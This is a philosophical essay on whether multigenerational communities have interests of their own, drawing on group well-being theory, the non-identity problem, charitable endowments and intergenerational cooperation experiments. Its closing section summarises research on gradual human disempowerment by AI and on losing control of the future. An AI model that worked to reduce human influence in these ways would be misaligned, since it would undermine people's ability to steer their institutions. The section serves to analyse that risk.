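If everyone in the town wants to know how the star moves, "the town wants to know" may just be shorthand for that. The town has a better claim to an aim of its own if its members don't share it. The entry on group rights in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view of Christian List and Philip Pettit that an organised group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes but are not reducible to them. A small council shows how this can happen. Its three members agree that the town should start measuring if it can see the star clearly and afford the work.

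| Councillor | Can the town see the star? | Can it afford the work? | Should it start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the council votes on the two reasons and accepts what follows from them, it will start the work, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Over time, the town's aims can move even further from those of its members. If repealing part of the charter takes a two-thirds majority, the town can keep an aim that 60 per cent of its living members reject and whose authors are all dead. So it is fairly plausible that a town with a council and a charter can have an aim of its own.

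### Whether no generation gains

People who spend their lives measuring a star usually care what becomes of the measurements. If a person's well-being depends partly on whether her hopes come true, even after her death, the discovery may benefit every generation that hoped for it. If that benefit is worth 2 units to each generation, the first nine gain 1 each on balance and the tenth gains 1.5, so the premise that no generation gains is false.

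A supporter of the argument who denies that fulfilled hopes make people better off would struggle to explain why a fulfilled aim should make the town better off. Takahashi, whose case for group well-being relies partly on such aims, assumes that the same theory of well-being applies to people and groups. On that assumption, the supporter can't count success as a benefit to the town but not to the astronomers.

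The town still exists when the answer arrives, while the first nine generations are dead, and this difference might help the argument. Someone who thinks that only those who exist at the time can benefit could count the town and exclude the dead. But the tenth generation is also alive, and it will gain on balance if it cares about the answer. The argument is therefore strongest if nobody in that generation cares and only the charter keeps the project going, but that is also the case in which it is hardest to believe that success matters.

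### Whether the good has to be good for someone

A discovery might be worth making even if it is good for nobody, as Knutzen thinks progress in science can be. So even if learning how the star moves is worthwhile, that doesn't show that it benefits the town. There would be stronger evidence of a benefit if something seemed to be missing when the town across the river made the same discovery first. Many townspeople would feel that something was missing, but their attachment to the town explains this. Without that attachment, there is little reason to care which town makes the discovery.

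Ordinary talk about companies gives some support to the view that a community can have interests of its own. In an example of Takahashi's, a company raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. All its employees and shareholders are better off, yet we may say that the decision was bad for the company, which is losing assets. If a group can lose while its members gain, perhaps the reverse is also possible.

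But companies and towns have later members too. If the town's council sold the harbour and shared out the money, everyone alive might gain, and people would still say the sale was bad for the town. The harm to townspeople who will need a harbour in fifty years is enough to explain why. To find an interest that belongs only to the company, we would need a case where its generosity hurts nobody, now or later. If it closed a few years early, for example, and all its staff and customers did equally well elsewhere, it wouldn't be obvious that anything bad had happened to anyone.

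### Policies that change who is born

The non-identity problem seems to give a stronger reason to accept a collective bearer, because it produces cases where something has gone wrong although no individual is worse off. Page (1999), in *Intergenerational Justice and Climate Change*, describes a choice between two policies. Under Depletion, people keep burning fossil fuels and do nothing to compensate their successors. Under Conservation, they switch to renewable energy, limit emissions and protect vulnerable coasts. After a century or two, many people under Depletion have lives that are worth living but much worse than the lives people would have had under Conservation. However, these people would not have existed under Conservation, because the choice of policy affects who is born.

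Page shows that four attractive beliefs then conflict:

1. Choosing Depletion is wrong.
2. A policy can be wrong only if it harms a particular person.
3. A policy harms a person only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
4. The people who live under Depletion would not have existed without it.

The philosopher David Heyd gives up the belief that Depletion is unjust, and concludes that we have no obligations of justice to the great majority of future people. Page looks for a solution in collective interests instead. On the natural version of this view, a policy can also be wrong because it harms a particular group. Suppose a nation that exists now will have 10 million members in 2200 whichever policy its government chooses, and their well-being will average 8 under Conservation and 5 under Depletion. Under Depletion, the nation may be worse off even though no member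 is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

But policies also affect which groups exist. Rising seas might drive two island peoples to settle together inland, where their great-grandchildren become a third people with its own language. This people would not have existed without Depletion, so Depletion can't have made it worse off. The two island peoples did exist when governments chose the policy, and one could say that Depletion harmed them by ending them. But if their last members lived comfortably and only the new people lives in misery, this complaint is not about the group that suffers. And few of today's nations may survive a thousand years under either policy.

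A single generation can't be the bearer of the interest. Johnson (2003), in *Future Generations and Contemporary Ethics*, points out that "those who will be alive in the year 2345" refers to nobody in particular until 2345, and that everything we do affects who those people will be. He proposes humanity instead. In his view, a species is a living thing spread out in space and time and, like any living thing, an ongoing process that maintains itself while its material changes. It isn't a set of individuals, he argues, because a set can't evolve, split or go extinct. Humanity exists now and, unless it dies out, will exist under both policies.

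But harm to the group, whether a nation or humanity, may not be what makes Depletion wrong. Depletion seems no better if the 10 million people whose well-being averages 5 are scattered hermits who belong to no nation. And if a nation's well-being is its members' average, saying that the nation is worse off only restates the comparison between two sets of people. If a nation's well-being is something else, such as military power, the nation might do well under Depletion while its members do badly, and then we could not object that the nation is worse off.

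Some philosophers respond to the problem without treating the community as a bearer of interests. Ernest Partridge, as Johnson reports, drops the requirement that a wrong act affect particular individuals, and holds that we can choose between better and worse conditions for whoever will live. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, keeps to the points of view of particular individuals. In his view, the suffering in a future life is a reason that can require us not to create that life, whereas its happiness can only permit us to create it. If Depletion would lead to lives with more suffering, that counts against it even though the people who suffer would not otherwise exist. This seems to help less if people under Depletion would be less happy but would not suffer more.

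*Social groups and normative individualism* argues that individualism is correct in metaethics, but that groups can still be irreducible subjects of concern when we evaluate or recommend something. On this view, a government might judge its climate policy by how a people fares without assuming that the people has a good that competes with its members' good.

### Ten losses of 10 per cent

Gradual losses provide another argument for a collective bearer. If each of ten generations lets a tenth of what it inherited, perhaps woodland, records or skilled trades, disappear and accepts the loss as small, the eleventh inherits 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of what the first did. No generation saw more than a tenth disappear, so the whole loss seems to have happened to the community, which alone existed throughout.

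But we can measure a loss against what someone had before or against what she would have had otherwise. By the second measure, the eleventh generation bears the whole loss of 65, although it never had any of what was lost. Earlier generations bear part of it, 10 for the second and 19 for the third. From the second generation to the eleventh, the shortfalls add up to about 4.1 times the first generation's inheritance. No single generation bears that total, but no further being has to bear it either, just as a family's combined height doesn't have to be the height of any one person.

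A defender could answer that the eleventh generation isn't worse off, because its members would never have been born if their predecessors had been more careful. That is the non-identity problem again, so the example would add nothing to the earlier argument. The new element is the fall over time, and the community did exist throughout it. But a lake that shrinks to 35 per cent of its volume over ten generations also exists throughout and undergoes the whole loss, and we don't conclude that the lake has a welfare. To conclude that the community has one, we would already have to know that it can be better or worse off.

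We don't need the community to explain why the losses are wrong, either. On a rule that Page takes from the political theorist Brian Barry, people who use up resources must compensate later generations so that they are no worse off than they would have been without the depletion. More efficient engines might make up for burnt coal, for example. Each of the ten generations breaks this rule if it offers nothing in return. (The rule faces the non-identity problem too, as Page points out.)

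The example does show that looking at each generation separately can be misleading. If a forest can't recover once less than half of it is left, the seventh generation destroys it by reducing it from 53 to 48 per cent, even though it takes no larger a share than earlier generations did. All seven generations contributed to the destruction, so its cause is collective, but its victims can still be individuals.

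### How a group's well-being might depend on its members'

Suppose that some groups do have well-being. Wiland distinguishes four views of how it relates to the well-being of the members:

- On the eliminative view, groups have no well-being. Wiland finds this plausible for a crowd waiting outside a shop.
- On the reductive view, a group's well-being is some mathematical function of its members' well-being, such as the average.
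- On the independent view, it consists in something else, such as a firm's profits.
- On the partial view, it depends both on how the members fare and on something else, such as success in the group's mission.

He thinks that different views may be right about different groups.

The reductive view gives strange results when most of the members are dead. If a nation has 90 million dead members whose well-being averaged 4 and 10 million living members who average 8, its overall average is 4.4. If the living rise to 9, the overall average rises only to 4.5. On this view, the living can do less for a nation the longer its history, and a nation with a wretched past could hardly be doing well today, however happy its people were. Counting unborn members makes matters worse, because nobody knows how many there will be.

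One could avoid this by separating a nation's present well-being from how well its whole history has gone, as we do with a person's life. Its present well-being would then depend only on the living. But neither figure helps the argument about the star. Measuring the star lowers average well-being in every generation, so the project is bad for the town on a reductive view that averages well-being.

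The independent view allows the town to gain while all its people lose. It also allows a nation to flourish by winning wars while its citizens starve, which most people would call a disaster for the nation. The partial view avoids that extreme. If the town's well-being depends on both its members' average well-being and how far it achieves its aims, the discovery could outweigh the small losses. But whether it does depends on how much weight the aims get, which the partial view doesn't specify. A supporter who gives the aims a large weight because she already thinks the discovery benefits the town is arguing in a circle.

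Wiland also asks whether members can benefit from their group's success. He imagines two runners who each finish sixth on their team, where only the first five count. They run the same time and feel the same about the result, but only one is on the winning team. He finds it at least plausible that she is better off just because her team is. If this extends to dead members of a town, the mason benefits whenever the town prospers, and every generation might gain from learning how the star moves.

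That would be a second reason to reject the premise that no generation gains, but it has an odd consequence. If every dead member benefits a little from a nation's success, a football victory does far more good in an old nation than in a young one with the same living population, because many more of the old nation's members have died. It seems more sensible to limit the benefit to living members, or to the dead who worked for that success. Wiland thinks that groups and members are most likely to depend on each other's well-being if the group exists to look after its members and they identify with it, as in families and unions, but the dead and the unborn don't identify with anything.

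### Well-being without experience

If well-being requires consciousness, as is commonly held, the argument fails earlier, since a town has no experiences. Takahashi grants for the sake of argument that no group is conscious, but he disputes the requirement. He points out that most theories of well-being imply that organised groups have well-being. If getting what one wants makes one better off, a charity that wants to reduce poverty is better off when poverty falls. If achievement is good for the achiever, it can be good for groups too. Only theories that base well-being entirely on conscious experience seem to rule groups out.

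Takahashi doubts that even those theories do. He imagines Daisy, who is awake and talks to people but, since an accident, can no longer feel pleasure or pain or want anything. If only pleasure and pain matter, her well-being is zero. That is still a level of well-being, since we can say she is worse off than she used to be. A group might likewise have a well-being of zero. But if the town's well-being can only be zero, learning how the star moves can't raise it.

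Takahashi's counterexample to the requirement is a man called Ian, who lives for 75 years but has the capacity for consciousness in only 15 of them, in three periods of five years. We can say that Ian's life as a whole went badly for him, although he lacked that capacity for most of it. Takahashi therefore proposes a weaker requirement, that something can have well-being only if it is capable of consciousness or has a part that has well-being. A town meets this requirement because it has people as parts.

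Someone who accepts the original requirement can reply that Ian himself was conscious in three periods of his life, while the town itself is never conscious. Takahashi moves from periods of a life to members of a group by treating time and space alike, and he concedes that the analogy is not a robust argument on its own. He also says that passing the weaker test isn't enough for having well-being, since a forest with monkeys in it passes too.

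A community that includes the dead and the unborn passes this test easily, since some of its members are conscious now. Even a people that died out centuries ago has members who once had well-being. The case for the community's having interests therefore rests on its desires and achievements, and only the living can carry out the procedures that produce them. The dead can influence the council through the charter, but the unborn can't influence it. If the council stops measuring the star by the sixth generation, the town no longer wants to know how the star moves, and it is doubtful that a later discovery would be good for the town. Saying that the old aim still counts raises the same problem as asking whether it is good for a woman of fifty to become the ballerina she wanted to be at six.

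Patterson (2025), in *The Good Life & Group Agents*, also argues that groups have a well-being that isn't a simple function of their members' well-being. In his view, a group agent's good involves its capacity to realise its narrative self-identity by acting autonomously. This account suits a nation with a long history better than an account based on current wants, because the nation's story can include its founders and successors. But some national stories are about conquest, and it isn't clear that acting one out would make a nation better off.

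Even if nations have well-being, it may have little moral weight. Takahashi is inclined to give groups only partial moral status. A nation's interest in completing a project would then be a weak reason for asking people to make serious sacrifices, especially if none of them cared about the project.

### An interest in acting together

On the main rival explanation, the group is an agent but the interest belongs to its members. In *Group Agents and Moral Status*, Lovett and Riedener accept that organisations have beliefs, desires and intentions, but deny that they have welfare. They ask why we seem to owe organisations some of the things we owe people but not others. Breaking up an oil company isn't murder, and a bank has no right to vote. But if you promise the University of Oxford that you'll set up a graduate programme and then don't, you seem to wrong the university.

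Suppose you promise a university a programme. You can't simply owe it to the people who accepted your promise, because they may all have left by the time it is due. Lovett and Riedener suggest that individuals have an interest in taking part willingly in successful group action, and that breaking the promise damages this interest in whoever belongs to the university at the time. As members leave, the interest passes to their successors. The obligation therefore appears to be owed to the university throughout, although the university itself is never better or worse off.

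This explanation works well for communities that outlive their members, because it needs only some willing participants at each time. It also implies a benefit to the star-watchers that was missing from the argument about the star. Lovett and Riedener think that group action is valuable partly because its scale can be so impressive, and ten generations of careful measurement would surely be impressive in this way. Each generation that took part willingly might therefore gain from the project's success, if people can benefit from what happens after their deaths. People not yet born would acquire an interest in that success only when they joined in.

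The word "willingly" creates a problem, however. In another of their examples, a successful lawyer grew up in an orphanage that now needs money. If all its staff have come to hate their jobs, they get nothing from taking part in its success, so by this account they have no claim on his help. Most people would say he should still help. He could do so for the children's sake, but that would be a reason to help any orphanage, and Lovett and Riedener themselves think he should support the one that raised him.

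Something similar happens with states. Lovett and Riedener argue that citizens of a democracy take part in what their state does, while most subjects of an autocracy either take no part or do so unwillingly. A nation that had three dictatorships in two centuries would gain and lose most of these claims several times, even if its people worked on the same dictionary throughout. The explanation for why the dictionary mattered all that time would have to come from the lexicographers' concern for it or from its readers.

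### Small interests that add up

Joseph Raz offers another way to explain group claims through the interests of individuals. *Group rights and shared interests* (Preda, 2013) examines his account. One cyclist's interest in a cycle path isn't enough to oblige a city to build one, but the combined interests of all its cyclists might be enough. Raz thinks the cyclists can then have a right as a group that none of them has alone.

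The same reasoning applies to generations. Suppose a coastal path would cost 50 units to build and last for ten generations, and walkers in each generation would gain a total of 10 units from it. No single generation's interest is enough to justify the cost, but the combined interests of all ten, worth 100 units, are. In that sense, a sufficient interest can exist that no single generation holds, even if the town is nothing more than its people. But this account requires the path to benefit people in several generations, so it cannot justify a project that leaves every generation worse off.

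Preda doubts that shared interests can give a right to the group rather than to its individual members. She says adding up similar interests is like an orchestra playing a single note, which gets louder but remains the same note. If the right belongs jointly to exactly those people whose interests justify it, it should disappear when one of them leaves, and it can't extend to anyone who joins later. This is a particular problem for a community that spans generations, since its membership isn't complete until it ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, suggests that constant changes in membership may not matter much in practice if the interest continues.

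Preda concludes that a group right based on interests requires an interest that belongs to the group over and above its members. She observes that people who want to protect a culture's survival often have in mind a group that extends into the past and the future. She argues only that those who claim the right must assume such an interest, not that any group has one. They could also stop claiming a right and still give the same reasons for what they want. The coastal path, for example, may be well worth building even if no group has a right to it.

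### A nation and humanity

A nation with a parliament, courts and a treasury can adopt a goal, spend money on it for two centuries and succeed or fail. If Takahashi is right, this may be enough for the success to benefit the nation. Strictly speaking, though, the state makes these decisions, and some nations, such as the Kurds, have no state of their own. Takahashi takes no position on groups that are not organised. It would be strange if a conqueror, by abolishing a people's parliament, could make that people incapable of being harmed, since the abolition is one of the things they would complain about. Defenders of group well-being therefore need either a looser idea of organisation, which could include parties, churches and schools, or another reason to think such a people has a welfare.

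Humanity has never had a parliament. International bodies make decisions, but most people have no part in them, and countries can often ignore the results. If every country agreed to set up a world parliament, humanity might acquire aims and therefore, on a theory that ties a group's well-being to its aims, well-being. Extinction would then be bad for humanity only once the parliament existed. It is more natural to say that the countries would have created a new organisation, whose good would not be the same as humanity's.

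Organisation may not be the right test. Wiland suspects that the nature of a group's well-being depends more on its aims than on its organisation, and he cites the chess players in a New York park as an unorganised group with its own well-being. But the players at least have chess in common, whereas human beings pursue thousands of aims, many of which conflict, and even science is something most people have never worked on.

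A theory that doesn't rely on aims would suit humanity better. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* counts two things towards a species' well-being: the welfare that individuals owe to features of their species, such as its social organisation, and those features themselves, as far as they support individuals' welfare. For humans, the features might include language and the long education of children. A collapse of schooling everywhere would then be bad for humanity, even though humanity never decided to have schools. But because the features count only as far as they support individuals' welfare, a project that made every individual worse off could not be good for humanity on this account.

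If species are living things, as Johnson holds, they could perhaps have needs that don't derive from anybody's welfare, as a tree needs water. Lovett and Riedener allow that organisations have interests in the sense in which plants have an interest in good light, but they deny that such interests can support moral claims. Someone who thinks we can wrong a tree may accept that we can also wrong humanity, but anyone else who accepts this would need to explain why a species matters in a way that a tree does not.

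No community is therefore a strong candidate in every respect. Humanity is best suited to dealing with the non-identity problem, because it will be the same humanity whichever climate policy people choose, but its claim to have a welfare is weak. A well-organised state has a stronger claim to have one, but the choice of policy may determine whether it still exists when the damage comes.

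## Who may say what the community's interest is

Someone has to say what a nation's interest is before anyone can act on it, whether that interest belongs to the nation itself or to its members over time. Only the living can do that, and they have interests of their own. Politics is mostly bargaining, and MacKenzie (2013) points out in *Future Publics* that nobody can bargain with the past or ally with people who don't exist yet.

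Suppose the council of the wall-building town announces that the founders would have wanted a bigger harbour, that later generations will need one, and that everyone must pay a new tax to build it. A taxpayer might doubt that the council knows what the founders wanted or what unborn people will want. She might accept both claims and still ask how much those wishes should count against her own need to pay rent. Or she might object that three councillors own the quarry that will supply the stone. Better evidence could resolve only the first objection. Replacing the councillors could resolve only the third.

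The dead leave wills, letters and charters, but most of these come from people who could write and had property. The founders may also never have considered the question at hand, such as whether to build for ships of a kind they had never seen. What the unborn will want depends partly on what the living teach them. In *Representing future generations*, Dennis Thompson (2010) doubts that we can be confident people in the far future will want national parks, or even need renewable fuels. But he thinks we can reasonably assume that they won't want foul air, toxic chemicals or chronic disease, and that they will need some way of making decisions together. It is therefore easier to argue on their behalf against poisoning a river than for producing a dictionary.

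Counting a community's dead and unborn members doesn't settle how much weight they should get. If every dead member had a vote, the living could hardly change anything that earlier generations had agreed on. Giving every unborn member a vote would let whoever guessed those votes decide everything.

### A fund to free slaves who could no longer be found

Charitable endowments raise all these problems on a small scale. A donor sets property aside, and trustees must spend the income on the donor's chosen purpose, often forever. Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, reports that the number of American foundations tripled between 1985 and 2011, to 92,990, and that their assets grew from $95 billion to $641 billion, adjusted for inflation.

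Thomas Betton, an Englishman who died in 1723, left half his trust's income "forever" to ransom British slaves in Turkey or on the Barbary coast of North Africa. That slave trade ended in the 1830s. Bryan Mullanphy of St Louis, who died in 1851, left a fund for poor travellers and immigrants passing through the city to settle the West, and within a few decades there were hardly any such people. Trustees who strictly followed either man's terms would have let the money pile up.

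Even a sensible endowment binds people who never agreed to its terms. We put up with our contemporaries' charities partly because they have to put up with ours, but later generations can't impose theirs on us. A charity also shapes public life in a way that money left to a nephew usually doesn't. Lechterman therefore asks whether endowments violate what he calls generational sovereignty, a generation's claim to run its own affairs.

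Lechterman first considers the view that self-government matters even when outsiders would govern better. Following the political theorist Jake Zuehl, he says that a people governs itself if its core institutions reflect its core values through democratic decisions, even if it doesn't control every detail. Endowments can be compatible with this because they supply only part of the money for good causes, and most have little to do with basic rights. A legislature can also override them, for instance by nationalising health care. Lechterman adds that perpetual constitutions are harder to defend in this way, because they can dominate later generations in a way that endowments don't. This difficulty would also apply to Burke's entailed constitution.

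The other part of his argument concerns knowledge. One person may have authority over another if the other is better off obeying, so a dead donor's terms should bind later people only if those people are better off following them. Betton's terms fail this test because he wrongly assumed the slave trade would continue.

Marie Robertson's gift to Princeton is less straightforward. In 1961 she gave the university money to educate people for government service. The university later used some of it to train students for public service outside government, arguing that the labour market had changed, and her family objected. Lechterman supposes, for illustration, that she thought official agencies more accountable than private contractors. If so, she disagreed with the university and may have been right; she hadn't failed to foresee anything. Keeping terms like hers forces the living to deal with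 an opinion they might otherwise ignore. He concludes that the living should be able to revise terms that depend on plainly false beliefs but should keep those that are merely controversial.

This distinction is useful, but the living have to apply it, and they may want the money. Princeton, for example, gained more freedom to spend Robertson's gift if her terms were obsolete. John Stuart Mill worried that officials would raid trusts to cover gaps in their budgets. He proposed reviewing each trust after a fixed period, no longer than a prudent person can foresee. Under his proposal, officials could change a trust's terms only if those terms had become obsolete, and they would have to choose a new purpose as close as possible to the old one.

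Courts already have a similar power under a doctrine called *cy-près*. Traditionally they could use it only when a donor's terms had become illegal or impossible to carry out. About half of American states have loosened the rule, and a model code that many states have adopted also covers terms that have become wasteful. But an interested person must first bring a case. Lechterman wants automatic reviews, perhaps of a sample of trusts, as with tax audits.

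In his theory, dead donors have influence because following their terms can benefit later people. Whether Betton himself would be worse off if the trustees ignored him is irrelevant. Someone who believes that people can be harmed after they die would want to add something for Betton's sake, such as a preference for freeing slaves elsewhere over building an opera house. Mill's rule about choosing a similar purpose would probably produce that preference anyway.

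### Sharing a pool with people who come later

Laboratory games can measure how much weight people give to their successors when doing so costs them money. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) had successive groups of five draw on a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. After each group there was an 80 per cent chance of another. The researchers started 20 pools under each set of rules.

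When members decided individually, 68 per cent took a fair share of 10 units or less. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools due to pass to a second group survived the first, and none was left for a fourth. When each member instead proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal, 88 per cent proposed 10 units or less and all 20 pools survived.

Arithmetic explains much of this difference. Suppose that 68 per cent of people are cooperative and take 10 units each, while everyone else takes 20. Without a vote, the pool refills only if all five members are cooperative, which has a probability of about 15 per cent (0.68⁵). With a vote, three cooperative members are enough, and the probability rises to about 81 per cent. If 88 per cent of people are cooperative, the probability with a vote is about 99 per cent.

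Hauser and colleagues think that voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back if others did. A Practical Ethics blog post about the experiment leaves open whether voting made more people feel responsible or gave confidence to those who already did. But the vote had to bind everyone. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5 per cent of pools lasted fifteen generations when the vote bound only three of the five members, compared with 84 per cent when it bound all five.

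Later experiments support the idea that conflict among contemporaries causes much of the failure to cooperate with future generations. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, compared 137 people who each decided alone for a generation with 123 who decided in threes without communicating. In the first generation, 97.8 per cent of those deciding alone left enough for the pool to refill, while 69.9 per cent of those in threes kept to a fair share. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, found that voting also sustains cooperation when players are unsure how much they can safely take.

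### Speaking for an imaginary generation

In Hauser's game, successors had no one to argue for them. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, gave some groups a representative of the future. They recruited 210 students at a Japanese university and analysed the choices of 180, who formed twelve chains of five three-person groups. The first group in a chain could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Each later group had the same choice, but both amounts fell by 900 yen whenever the group before it took the larger sum. In seven of the chains, one member of each group was told to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although this person was still paid from the present group's money.

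Of the 35 groups with a representative, 21 (60 per cent) chose the sustainable option, compared with 7 of the 25 groups (28 per cent) without one. The representatives seem to have persuaded others, since about 54 per cent of the other members in their groups came to favour the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of members in ordinary groups. A questionnaire identified people who tended to care about others' outcomes. Without a representative, groups chose the sustainable option only if all three members were such people. With a representative, 13 of the 21 groups that had fewer than three such members chose it.

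Kamijo and colleagues warn that students may have wanted to please the professors running the experiment, and that they could see their successors in the waiting room. Groups in a chain could also read their predecessors' choices on a whiteboard, so the 60 choices were not independent. Among the first groups, which had no earlier choices to read, five of the seven with a representative chose sustainably, compared with one of the five without. This difference is in the same direction as the overall result, but the sample is very small.

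*Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) reports a similar benefit in a one-person version of the game. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of the method in a public deliberation in a Japanese municipality. In the laboratory, everyone knows that the next group wants more yen, but people who speak for a town's future residents have to imagine what those residents want, and may imagine people much like themselves.

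All of this is fairly good evidence that many people will give something up for successors who can't repay them, but it isn't evidence either way about whether a community has an interest of its own. In Kamijo's game, five groups that always choose sustainably receive 13,500 yen in total, while five that never do receive 9,000. A player who adds up what people receive has enough reason to choose sustainably without supposing that the chain of groups is better off too.

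Group membership affects how people treat later generations. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes two studies, one with 1,393 participants in minimal groups, which researchers create for an experiment, and one with 1,781 in which the groups were Japan and China. In both, people chose more sustainably when later members of their own group would benefit, and more selfishly when outsiders would. The first study shows that this favouritism doesn't require centuries of common history. Another game could let players pay to preserve their group's name or customs when no later player would gain from it. If many paid, that would show that they cared about the group, but not that the group could be better or worse off.

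### The eternal nation

People can also invoke ancestors and descendants to get what they want from their contemporaries. Italy's Labour Charter of 1927, issued by Mussolini's Fascist Grand Council, begins by calling the nation an organism whose ends, life and means of action are superior to those of the individuals who compose it. The regime had banned strikes the year before. Because a nation can't speak for itself, officials could claim to speak for Italy and tell a worker who wanted higher wages that he was putting himself above it.

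The idea that a community has interests of its own is unusually easy for bad rulers to misuse, because the supposed beneficiary never speaks and the benefit can arrive after everyone who made sacrifices for it is dead. The supposed benefit also has no obvious limit. A minister who wants a sacrifice worth a million units of welfare can promise one unit to every citizen of the next thousand years, and if that isn't enough, he can extend the promise to two thousand years. This argument doesn't require the nation to have a welfare of its own, since it only adds up the welfare of future citizens.

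A politician who speaks for future generations may also gain personally. *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations regardless of the cost* reports that people who are altruistic toward future generations earn a good reputation however much others lose now. A politician might therefore win admiration for being generous with other people's money. The representatives in Kamijo's experiment took a share of the smaller sum themselves, so we have more reason to think they meant what they said.

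Dennis Thompson sees democracy's resistance to zealots and revolutionaries who demand great sacrifices from the living for a distant goal as a virtue. He also argues that present borders matter less the further ahead we look, because a state's future citizens may descend from people who now live elsewhere. If he is right, a leader who wants a war for the sake of the nation three centuries from now may be speaking for descendants of the enemy.

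But he says the same attention to living citizens becomes a vice when the good of future citizens is at stake. Politicians hold office for short terms and want quick results, and the people who will suffer most from their neglect can't vote. Refusing to hear any claim on behalf of the nation's future therefore favours whoever is alive. For example, a council can sell the town's harbour to enrich current residents without appealing to the eternal nation.

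The history of abuse is a reason to check anyone's claim about the nation's interest, but it isn't evidence that the nation has none. Children have interests even though parents can say "it's for your own good" when it's for theirs. The way a leader makes the claim affects whether anyone can check it. If he says that a sea wall will keep people's houses dry in 2150, engineers can check his figures, but they have nothing to check if he says that the nation's greatness requires the wall.

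### Rights, reversibility and renewal

Individual rights limit what anyone may do in the community's name, regardless of who is right about its interest. A council may tax a mason to pay for a wall, but it may not force her to haul stone or jail her for calling the wall a waste of money. Free speech also makes it easier for people to learn, for example, that three councillors own the quarry supplying the stone. However, the rights of the living do nothing for later generations if the council never starts building, and a foolish tax may violate nobody's rights.

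Another limit is to prefer decisions that later people can undo. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, point out that institutions tend to persist and discuss the danger that future rulers could lock in their power for a very long time. Since we can't predict much about the distant future, they suggest making institutions better at improving themselves instead of aiming at a fixed blueprint. Dennis Thompson likewise wants the living to act as trustees who keep later citizens in control of their own decisions. This suits our ignorance of what those citizens will want, but it doesn't always favour doing less, since people can abandon a half-built flood wall more easily than they can recover a flooded town.

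The living could also be required to renew their consent at intervals. Jefferson's rule that laws lapse after nineteen years is a strict version, and Mill's review of trusts is a milder one. Renewal gives people regular chances to challenge bad claims, but it can make long projects not worth starting. Suppose that each review of the sea wall has a 10 per cent chance of ending the work. With one review per generation, the chance of finishing is about 66 per cent (0.9⁴), and the expected benefit is 6.6 against an expected cost of 3.4. With a review every ten years, the chance of finishing falls to about 23 per cent (0.9¹⁴), and the expected benefit of 2.3 no longer covers the expected cost of about 2.4. These figures are too pessimistic if reviews mostly end projects that deserve to end.

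Only the living vote at a review, so renewal by itself gives the unborn no protection. Hauser's voters preserved the pool, but they lost only part of a small payment, and the vote bound everyone. A town could give somebody the job of arguing for later residents at each review, as Kamijo's groups did. It could also require a larger majority to stop work that nobody could restart. The mason would still have no guarantee that her successors would finish the wall, but Janna Thompson's test of what people may demand of their successors doesn't entitle her to one.

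## What a future managed by AI could frustrate

Votes and reviews protect a town only while its people can affect what happens there. For example, a council that wants to sell the harbour needs clerks to draw up the sale, and dockers can strike to oppose it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial intelligence could remove the need for such workers, and that this need is much of what has kept economies, states and cultures serving human beings.

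### How institutions came to serve people

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep large institutions roughly in line with what they want. People can act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence because institutions depend on them. An economy needs workers and pays them wages, which they spend on what they want. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator needs some of the population to cooperate. Customs need people to pass them on, and customs that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to its rivals.

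If AI systems can do people's work, institutions stop depending on people for it. Firms that insist on human decision-makers lose business to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies resembles an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Songs and ideologies could spread among AI systems even if they did people no good. A remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. For example, if the state pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this slow loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture "gradual disempowerment", and think it could happen without any AI system seeking power.

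In the worst outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people can no longer afford food or land. In a milder one, people stay wealthy and public services improve, but almost all economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to human beings. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree that people could permanently lose their influence while remaining prosperous. They add that delegating decisions to AI is not alone a permanent loss of influence, since people may still be able to replace the systems and change the arrangement.

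In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) try to say what people would lose if they lost control to AI. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Humanity's control is its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Humanity has no government, so its goals emerge from the ideas that billions of people argue about, copy and revise. It can still act on those goals. For example, after scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, countries agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover.

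On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite a field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed shifted users' political attitudes, and switching it off didn't shift them back. However, being able to set goals is not the same as having a welfare. The goals that emerge from billions of separate choices are also much looser than the formal decisions on which Takahashi bases the well-being of organised groups. The capacity to set goals may matter only because people benefit from it or care about it.

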